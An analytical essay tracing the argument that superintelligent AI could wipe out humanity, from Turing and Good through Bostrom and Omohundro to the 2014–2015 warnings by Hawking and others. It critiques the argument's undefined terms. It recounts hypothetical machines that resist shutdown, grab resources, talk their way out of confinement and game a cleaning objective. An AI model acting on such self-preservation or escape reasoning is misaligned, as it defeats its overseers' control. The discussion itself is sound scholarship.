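# Public warnings about superintelligent AI since 2014, and the criticism that their central terms were left undefined

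## The argument and its terms before 2014

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly all areas. Since 2014, several physicists, philosophers and mathematicians, including Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström, have warned the public that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, a term some define more widely to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Critics reply that nobody has defined "intelligence", "superintelligence", "goal" and "existential risk" clearly enough for anyone to test the argument.

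The argument is older than the publicity. Its parts had all appeared in print by 2012, and together they run as follows:

1. Machines may come to surpass human beings in nearly all intellectual work.
2. Machines that surpass us will also design machines better than we do, so they may improve themselves or build better successors, each round faster than the last. This supposed feedback process is the "intelligence explosion".
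3. What such a machine pursues for its own sake, its final goal, need not be anything that people value.
4. Most final goals make it useful to stay in existence and to gather resources.
5. So a superintelligent machine whose final goal leaves us out will probably take what we live on and stop us from interfering, and humanity may die out.

The people who contributed these steps did not all believe the conclusion. One of them thought that human survival depended on building the machine.

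### Machines that outstrip us

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins a timeline of early ideas about the danger with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on the planet and urged his readers to destroy every machine. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, returned to Butler's idea after he had helped to develop early computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". He said that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

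Turing gave reasons why machines might become more capable than humans, but he did not explain why a more capable machine would take control, or what it would mean for a machine to want anything.

In 1950 Turing had proposed counting a machine as thinking if it could answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would. This is an operational definition, which gives people a test for deciding whether a term applies. But the test checks for resemblance to a human, so it cannot show whether a machine has surpassed one. Turing had no comparable test for his 1951 claim about machines outstripping humans.

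Turing also did not mention extinction there. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his warnings, from 1951, in which he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", a much milder outcome than extinction.

### The explosion and the docile machine

The second step came mainly from the British statistician I. J. Good. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to it in 1949, when he described automata that build more complex automata in a process that could become "explosive". According to Muehlhauser, Good had the whole idea in 1959. He expected that putting a good enough machine to work designing a better one would cause an explosion, leading either to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He added that the important thing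 would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Three years later, Good (1962) described the mechanics in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were spent in human form. Getting from the lizard to the baby would be a matter of money, and getting from the baby to "the baby Newton and better" would take only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. The result would be an "explosive" development in science, which Good defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

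In a now widely quoted passage, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that meets this definition can design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

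The first half of this is true by definition, but the explosion is not. Suppose each generation of machines is better at design than the last, but improvements also get harder to find, so that every gain is half the size of the one before. The gains then add up to less than twice the first one, however many generations follow. To get an explosion, Good had to assume that skill at design grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. He knew he was assuming something, because in 1962 he had discussed a possible ceiling to machine intelligence and called it "odds on" that none exists. By 1965 he was treating this as certain. He had also changed what explodes, from science to intelligence. One can at least try to compare the pace of science across periods, but his famous passage offers no scale for intelligence.

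Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humanity need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". People who quote him usually leave out both the opening and the proviso, according to an extract in Gizmodo from a book by James Barrat. With them included, the passage expresses a conditional hope. The condition is awkward because a machine that nobody yet controls would have to be trustworthy enough to explain how to control it. Good did not define "docile" in that sentence or say how anyone would check for it.

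Good returned to the problem in 1970, in a text that Muehlhauser excerpts. He wrote that cutting the power might not work because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. People would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. This is a better argument than Turing's because it describes how a capable machine could gain control, but Good still assumes that the machine would want to stay switched on.

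### Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, brought these ideas to a wider audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought it could come about through AI, but also through computer networks that "wake up", people merging with their computers, or biologists improving the human brain.

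Vinge did more than Good to say what "more intelligent" might mean, distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is more than that, though he conceded that it is hard to say precisely what. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would not reach human insight even if it ran at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience. The analogy persuades most people that there is a difference, but it gives no way to recognise a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge still thought that the best guesses about the future must start from strong superhumanity, which he had not defined precisely.

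Vinge's argument against locking the machine up does not have this problem, because it requires only a fast mind. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who in that time could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. Vinge assumed that the prisoner wants to get out. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, though not necessarily the most frightening, and used the different ways humans treat animals to illustrate fates that might be worse. He did not explain what goals would lead the machines to extinguish us.

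In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (the building of machines at the scale of molecules) share one danger, which is that they can copy themselves. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Joy took the forecast of very intelligent robots from other writers and did not try to define their intelligence. His main fear hardly required a definition, since a germ or a swarm of tiny machines can multiply out of control with very little intelligence. His warning is therefore less exposed to complaints about the word "intelligence", but it is also a different warning from the one in the five steps.

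### Any goal at all: the orthogonality thesis

Up to this point, the argument had covered what machines could do but not what they would aim for. Two authors took up the question of aims. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, who criticized the habit of attributing human motives to machines in a 2008 chapter called "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". His example was the pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a human woman attractive. He treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. People who expect a clever machine to share our values make the same mistake, because they assume any mind would see the worth of those values. The example removes one reason for trusting a machine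 but leaves open what the machine would want instead.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, quoted the passage about the monster and turned its point into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He asked readers to picture intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles ("orthogonal") on a graph, where each point represents a possible agent. A machine of any intelligence might therefore have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a certain beach, calculating the decimal places of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible.

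The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's argument depends on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. The definition let him avoid an old objection, that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is good and act on it. He allowed that there may be objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully grasps them must want to act on them. But an agent could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those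 that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom took no side on that and observed only that the man may be excellent at planning, and therefore highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Defining intelligence as skill at finding means makes the orthogonality thesis easy to defend, since such a skill can serve any end, but it also means the thesis establishes less than it may seem to. A footnote in the paper restricts the claim to what is logically possible. It does not follow that a designer could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal he liked, or that a bad goal is likely. The case for likelihood rests on another sentence, in which Bostrom said that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is a claim about engineering, and he did not argue for it at that point. It was plausible enough in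 2012, since nobody can write an instruction to be decent the way a programmer can write one to count. But a reader who doubts it can accept the orthogonality thesis in full without being afraid of superintelligent AI.

### Useful for almost anything: instrumental convergence

The fourth step came from Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) starts with a robot that plays chess. Omohundro thought that even this robot could do harm. Without special precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off and would try to acquire resources, because it can play more and better chess if it is running and has more computers to run on. He called such tendencies "drives", and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. His list included self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources and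 using them efficiently, and protecting the system's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes as better or worse.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He used the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, which are goals they pursue because these serve something else.

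Bostrom argued that an agent with a goal for the future often has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence, because it can make success more likely if it is still around to act. It also has a reason to stop others from changing its goal, since it is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it goes on wanting it. For software, Bostrom thought this second reason was more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little cause to care about any particular copy. He listed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain.

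The paperclip machine shows how the two theses fit together. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. Orthogonality explains why its intelligence will not lead it to drop such a silly goal, and convergence explains what it does next. As *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells the story, the system finds that it can make more paperclips by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and it works to keep its overseers from interfering because interference means fewer paperclips. Asking for less does not obviously help. If someone tells the machine to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to count again and to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

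The machine in this argument does not hate anyone. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes its attitude as indifference rather than malice. People need scarce resources to live, and a machine may have other uses for those resources.

Bostrom introduced the convergence thesis as applying to "almost any intelligent agent", but in the formal statement a few lines later he wrote "many intelligent agents". The difference affects how worried people should be, and the argument for survival as a subgoal supports the weaker wording better. That argument applies to agents that have goals about the future and can work out how their own existence affects those goals. A machine whose only goal is to finish its current calculation has much less to gain from still existing next year.

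The word "goal" also raises a problem of definition. In 1962 Good remarked that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, as part of an answer to people who said that machines cannot be properly motivated. The comparison was enough for his purposes, but instrumental convergence requires a system that plans. A missile steers towards its target without planning, so it does not work out that it should prevent someone from disarming it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a reply to Omohundro by Responsible Intelligent Systems, presses this point against the chess robot. It accepts talk of algorithms having goals as a convenience, but holds that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions the program searches. The objection works against an ordinary chess program, which can only choose chess moves and so cannot buy more computers. It is much weaker against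 a system that makes plans about the world at large and includes itself in those plans. Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about systems of the second kind, and Omohundro's abstract describes systems that strive to approximate "rational economic behavior". Burden et al. observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether a superintelligence would.

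Extinction does not follow from the two theses alone. In April 2012, the blog Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out that Bostrom defended two theses by name and left a third implicit. The argument also needs the claim that the useful tricks the machine finds are not benign, and that it is powerful enough to carry them out against us. The first two steps of the argument are meant to support that claim. If there is no intelligence explosion, and the paperclip machine is only somewhat cleverer than its owners, they may well be able to unplug it.

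### Four complaints about a word

Critics who say that the terms of this argument are "not well defined" may mean any of four things, some more damaging to the argument than others. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still be a bad one, because its premises may be false.

An undefined term keeps people from assessing a premise, but it does not by itself make the reasoning invalid. If a lodger is asked to "respect the Sunday rule" and nobody has told him what the rule is, he cannot judge whether his landlady is right that all the other lodgers respect it. Vinge's term "strong superhumanity" is nearly undefined in this way.

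A term can be vague in borderline cases and still be clear in others. "Take a coat if it's cold" doesn't specify a temperature, and people will disagree about whether a mild October evening counts, but nobody disagrees about a night of hard frost. Vagueness does no harm in an argument that uses only clear cases, and a machine that outdid every scientist, general and salesman at their own work would be a clear case of superintelligence by almost any definition. Vagueness becomes a problem when an argument relies on a long chain of small steps. If twenty degrees is not cold, then 19.9 is not cold either, and repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that frost is not cold. The usual diagnosis is that the logic is valid but one of the many premises is false, though nobody can identify which.

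A term may change its meaning during an argument, which philosophers call equivocation. For example, Anna is a good dentist, and good people keep their promises, so Anna will keep her promise. Both premises may be true and the conclusion false, because "good" means skilled in the first and honest in the second. Only this fault, of the four, can make an argument invalid. Using the word in one sense throughout restores validity, but then a premise usually becomes false, since skilled dentists do not always keep their promises. In the argument for extinction, the word that may change meaning is "intelligence". Good's definition covers all the intellectual activities of the cleverest human being, and Bostrom's covers skill at finding means to an end. If the first includes some ability that the second leaves out, such as reflecting on whether one's goals are worth having, then steps 2 and 3 may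 not be about the same machine.

Finally, a term may name something that nobody can measure. If two brothers lose their father, no instrument can show which of them misses him more, yet it can be true that one stayed away from work because he missed him. An argument that uses such a term can still be valid, though it is hard to test. Most people would agree that Good's machine did not arrive by the dates he gave, but without a scale for intelligence it is much harder to say how close it came, or whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

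### Who kept the subject alive

Good wrote in 1970 that someone should found an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, though at first he wanted to bring about advanced AI sooner. He wanted to build "Friendly AI", meaning a system whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. He later proposed that it should carry out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster, as far as those wishes agree. Burden et al. note that he did not specify how far they would have to agree. As he came to believe that advanced AI might be dangerous by default, the institute turned to the risks. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, held a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006, and in 2011 had its offices in four apartments in Berkeley. In January 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

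Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2005. The institute studied threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI.

Outside these two places the audience was small, and even people concerned about related dangers were sometimes unfriendly. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote about threats to civilisation in *Our Final Century*, put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, as Burden et al. recount. Much of the discussion took place on mailing lists and the website Less Wrong. When Muehlhauser posted his timeline there in March 2012, it received 28 comments, and one of the earliest commenters told him that it had perhaps not been worth his time to write.

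## The physicists' warning, 2014 and 2015

Two years after Muehlhauser's timeline, which drew 28 comments, much more famous writers brought the same ideas to readers of ordinary news sites. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* in the Huffington Post. The Independent, a British newspaper, soon ran a lightly edited version, *Stephen Hawking*. Its headline consisted of Hawking's name and a remark in quotation marks, although he had three co-authors and the remark does not appear in the article.

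The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, which starred Johnny Depp as a researcher, prompted the warning. The authors feared that viewers would dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and called doing so "potentially our worst mistake in history".

### The article, claim by claim

As evidence of progress, the authors listed self-driving cars, the computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They called these "merely symptoms of an IT arms race" and expected them to look small beside the achievements of the coming decades. The list shows that companies were spending money and that machines were getting better at particular tasks. But it doesn't show how close a quiz-winning computer is to a machine that outdoes us at nearly everything, because the authors gave no scale for comparing the two.

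The word "AI" also changes meaning. Siri counts as AI in the list, yet a few lines later the article reads "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history", which implies that AI does not exist yet. There AI must mean a machine at least as intelligent as a human. Using two different words would fix the inconsistency, but it would also expose the premise that progress on systems like Siri leads to machines that intelligent, which the article supports with little more than the list.

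"Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" states that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to perform more advanced computations than a human brain does. This argument from physics is its most distinctive, but the conclusion is much stronger than the premise supports. The premise is plausible, since a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on energy from food, and it would be surprising if evolution had reached the physical maximum under those limits. But physics also permits a city on Mars, and that does not tell us whether anyone will manage to build one. The argument is also about computation, and by 2014 pocket calculators had long outdone everyone at arithmetic without being intelligent. The article does not explain how better computation would lead to greater intelligence.

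The article then described an intelligence explosion, in which machines with superhuman intelligence "could repeatedly improve their design even further", and credited I. J. Good with having realised this in 1965. Its claim is easier to defend than Good's, because he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

They then imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it will arrive in a few decades, and asked whether we would answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". The comparison is a fair criticism of neglect, since people who expect something momentous in thirty years shouldn't wait thirty years before thinking about it. But it also adds two assumptions. The first is that superintelligent AI will arrive, as the aliens have said they will, although the authors had claimed only that an explosive transition is possible. The second is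 that the machine will have purposes of its own, since aliens who cross space to visit us presumably want something.

The article closes with a call for research. The authors wrote that little serious work was going on outside four non-profit institutes: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded in March 2014. CSER announced the article on its website as the work of its "advisors" Tegmark, Russell and Hawking, together with Wilczek. The Independent's notes on the authors mention none of these ties. The authors may still be right, but readers might have wanted to know about their connections to the institutes.

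The article gives no reason why a very intelligent machine would harm anyone. It contains neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence, though Bostrom had set out both in 2012. It says only that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Of the five steps, it argues for machines that surpass us and for the intelligence explosion, then moves directly to the danger.

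The article defined none of its main terms. It came closest with "singularity", because it described the process the word names. For superhuman intelligence it gave examples, inviting readers to imagine technology "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons that we cannot understand. Someone could turn these into tests, and a machine that passed all of them would be a clear case of superintelligence. The article left readers to interpret "AI", "highly intelligent machines", "controlled" and "the risks" for themselves. It said that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, but did not say outright that humanity might die out. Such omissions are not unusual in a short newspaper article, and the gap about goals weakens the argument more than the missing definitions do.

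### Hawking from 2014 to 2015

In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about the technology that helped him to speak, some of which used AI. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* quotes him as replying that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Fortune's *Forget the naysayers, robots pose no threat to humanity, these experts say* (2015) reports that he feared this because machines could redesign themselves far faster than biological evolution.

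"Full" is the important word in that sentence, and others had to guess what it meant. In *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, Dowe (2014) took the question to be whether "thinking machines" would take over from us. City A.M. wrote of a "robot revolution" and cited as evidence a program that had passed a version of Turing's test in June by fooling 30 per cent of the judges. Turing's test is the one operational definition that most readers know, but a program that can pass for a human in conversation may not be able to redesign itself.

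Better definitions were available. That same month Muehlhauser, by then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the worry in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He took his terms from a survey of highly cited AI scientists. "High-level machine intelligence" was AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and superintelligence was AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Professions can be counted, and performance in many of them is measured. The scientists gave an average probability of 40 per cent to an outcome that is "on balance good" and 8 per cent to "existential catastrophe", which Muehlhauser did not explain in the piece. He also warned against trusting the scientists' predicted dates, since skill at building AI systems does not bring skill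 at long-term forecasting.

Hawking gave his fullest account in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers. A teacher of AI complained that the press presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say, and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and that we would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with ours. He asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project and flooding an anthill in the region, without hating ants.

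"Competence" here is skill at finding means to an end, which Bostrom had called intelligence. Hawking also supplied the steps that the 2014 article had left out. He wrote that an AI that people design "can in principle have any drives or goals", which is the orthogonality thesis in brief. He cited Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and to acquire resources, as a step towards "whatever goal it has". Like Bostrom's "almost any intelligent agent", that phrase is too broad, though "probably" softens the claim somewhat.

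When another user asked how clever a machine could safely become, Hawking proposed a testable threshold, the point at which an AI is better than humans at designing AI and can improve itself without their help. Beyond that point there might be an intelligence explosion, ending in "machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails". This comparison is harder to interpret, because it requires a scale on which to measure both gaps. It also fits badly with the anthill example. If intelligence is skill at achieving one's goals, a snail that finds food every night is fairly intelligent. We consider ourselves more intelligent than snails mostly because we can pursue many more kinds of goals in many more places, which is a matter of range as well as competence.

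The same user had asked whether a creature can be more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that we are smarter than our ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. But Einstein's parents did not design him, so Hawking was answering a slightly different question. A chess program that beats its programmers would have been a better example.

Hawking did not predict when human-level AI would arrive. He told a recent graduate that he was not talking about current breakthroughs and that nobody should trust people who claim to know whether human-level AI will arrive in their lifetime. He avoided Good's mistake of naming a year, but this also meant that no event in the next few decades could count against him.

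### The open letter and its research agenda

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 70 researchers to Puerto Rico for three days of talks on AI safety, and invited no reporters. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, as did leading AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided talk of danger was maligning his field, also signed.

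People who disagreed strongly could all sign the letter because its demands are so modest. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its strongest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It calls the dangers "potential pitfalls" and never uses the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The 2014 article had listed war first among the evils that AI might end, and the letter repeats that passage almost word for word but omits war.

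The letter does define intelligence, if only loosely. The signatories wrote that in AI research the word is related to statistical and economic ideas of rationality, "colloquially, the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". Whether an intelligent machine could be dangerous under this definition depends on what "good" means. An economist calls a decision good if it serves the preferences of the person who makes it, whatever those are, so an intelligent machine may be dangerous. If a good decision has to be wise or decent, an intelligent machine is safe by definition. The mention of economics suggests the first meaning, but someone who saw only the colloquial definition could easily assume the second.

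The letter came with a twelve-page research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It began with near-term problems, such as which jobs machines will take over, who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether an army can use autonomous weapons lawfully. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted that some of these questions depend on definitions. For example, before governments can ban autonomous weapons, somebody has to define "autonomy" precisely.

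"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" bases its discussion of safety on what engineers can prove about a system, in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a perfect proof can still do harm if the real world does not satisfy φ or if ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. According to the paper, no proof can catch this sort of mistake because nobody has formally defined "beneficial" and "desirable".

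The objection that nobody knows exactly what "beneficial" means restates a problem that the agenda lists for research. This is a defence against the complaint about undefined words when they describe goals, but it does not cover "superintelligence", which describes the machine.

For the long term, the authors considered systems that learn "with human-like breadth and surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". They argued that few people could be confident that the chance of building them is negligible, and recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" in 1933. They therefore thought a modest investment in safety made sense, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. The Rutherford example is one-sided, since forecasts have also been too optimistic, as when Good expected his machine by 1978. The insurance argument is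 stronger because it calls for only modest spending, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and nobody had comparable figures for AI.

The agenda treats the older arguments as open questions. It introduces Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims about survival and resources with the words "it has been argued", and asks under what conditions gathering resources is the best strategy for a system. It mentions superintelligence and the intelligence explosion by name only at the end of the long-term part, where it quotes a panel that the main American association of AI researchers convened in 2008 and 2009. The panel's members were mostly sceptical of an explosion, and some of them recommended more research to "better define" the term. The warners' own agenda therefore includes the complaint that "intelligence explosion" is poorly defined, but it doesn't supply a definition.

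### Testing the charge of distortion

The computer scientists Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin later complained that the media had grossly distorted the letter. Some reports from that January support their complaint.

Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, an article for the technology site CNET, with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" and wrote that machines would become smarter than people, "when -- not if". The agenda had claimed only that the chance of this is not negligible. Gorey (2015) put a picture of the Terminator above *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal*, whose full headline described a deal to keep AI from ending humanity. The signatories recommended research, but they made no deal and promised nothing about humanity's survival. Gorey quoted the letter accurately but also wrote that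 the group wanted more regulation, which the letter never mentions.

Other coverage was more accurate. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), from the news agency AFP, quotes the letter at length and fairly lists concerns from the agenda, with loss of control last. Most signatories would have accepted the headline of CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. The reports discussed here are too few to show how the press as a whole behaved, but their distortions are mostly in the headlines and openings, and Dubhashi and Lappin's charge is too sweeping.

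When Musk and Hawking signed a mild letter about research, journalists read the two men's earlier statements into it. In October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk had called AI probably "our biggest existential threat", asked for regulatory oversight, and spoken of "summoning the demon". *Newsletter 2015* (2015), from the University of Georgia's AI institute, said Musk had arguably set off the whole run of alarming articles. Hawking's statement about the end of the human race had followed in December.

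Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused those journalists of lying. Musk then announced that he would give $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, and spoke of scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. The magazine added a note conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The institute's letter was milder than both the headlines and the beliefs of several of its best-known signatories.

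Press coverage also distorted Hawking's answers on Reddit that autumn. The Independent reported that AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever", a crude but roughly accurate summary. Allen's *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI "Incompetence"* reversed his point.

### Why people listened to physicists

The press focused on Musk and Hawking mostly because they were famous. Popular Science complained that the two, neither of them an AI researcher, had become "the collective voice of AI panic" because reporters in a hurry could reuse their quotations. AFP named Hawking, Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as signatories of the letter, but none of the AI professors who had signed it.

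Physicists and astronomers had also helped found some of the institutions. The astronomer Martin Rees, who had once placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the visionary fringe, founded the Cambridge centre in 2012 with Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Hawking and Musk advised both bodies. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute when Musk entrusted it with his $10 million. Russell, who sat on the institute's board, received one of the grants, as TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015) reports. A small group was thus raising the alarm, funding the research and doing some of it. This is common in a new field and does not count against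 their arguments, but it makes their agreement weak evidence.

Several AI researchers resented hearing outsiders speak for them. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had contributed to both the letter and the agenda, told Popular Science that people with 20 or 30 years in the field knew the problem of complexity "a little better" than newcomers did. He said that something possible in principle may still be out of reach, even with enormous resources. In many problems, the work grows exponentially. A puzzle with thirty yes-or-no choices has about a billion possible solutions, and each additional choice doubles that number, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more choice in the same time.

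Selman's point is a direct reply to the argument about particles. Hawking's standing as a physicist lent weight to the claim that physics permits better computers than brains, which hardly anyone disputed. Selman's point concerns whether what physics permits is also feasible, and a physicist has no special authority on that question. It weakens the case that faster hardware alone would set off an intelligence explosion, but it applies less to a machine that finds cleverer methods, since people often solve hard problems without trying every possibility.

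The complaint about outsiders is weakened by the example of Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI and held much the same view as Hawking. In the TimesLIVE article he said that people go wrong in "thinking that there is only a threat if there is consciousness". In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a later version of the agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI" that some people had attached to their concerns.

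Selman and the physicists may also have differed more in vocabulary than in opinion. He told Popular Science that mainstream researchers expected human-level intelligence in 10 or 20 years, and added, "though I don't mean all aspects of intelligence". He meant that machines might see or recognise speech as well as humans do, one ability at a time. A newspaper reader who had just read Hawking's warning that "full" artificial intelligence could end the human race would have understood "human-level intelligence" very differently.

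## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its reviewers

In July 2014 Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The book gave reasons to fear superintelligent AI, which the physicists' article had not done. Bostrom repeated the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses from his 2012 paper. He added a definition of superintelligence, a list of the skills that would let a machine take over the world, and an equation for how fast its intelligence might grow. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Some reviewers complained that Bostrom's long argument depended on a word he had barely defined.

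### A tentative definition

Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). He did not specify how much is "greatly", how many domains a machine may fail in, or whose interest counts. This leaves many borderline cases, but the vagueness does little harm because *Superintelligence* is mostly about clear ones.

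The meaning of "humans" matters more. No single person can design an airliner, but an aircraft company can. Some large companies therefore already come close to being superintelligences if the term only requires beating individuals. Beating everyone working together would be far harder.

Bostrom distinguished several forms of superintelligence. Grace (2014) summarises them in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. A "speed" superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A "collective" superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves with more minds or better organisation. A "quality" superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

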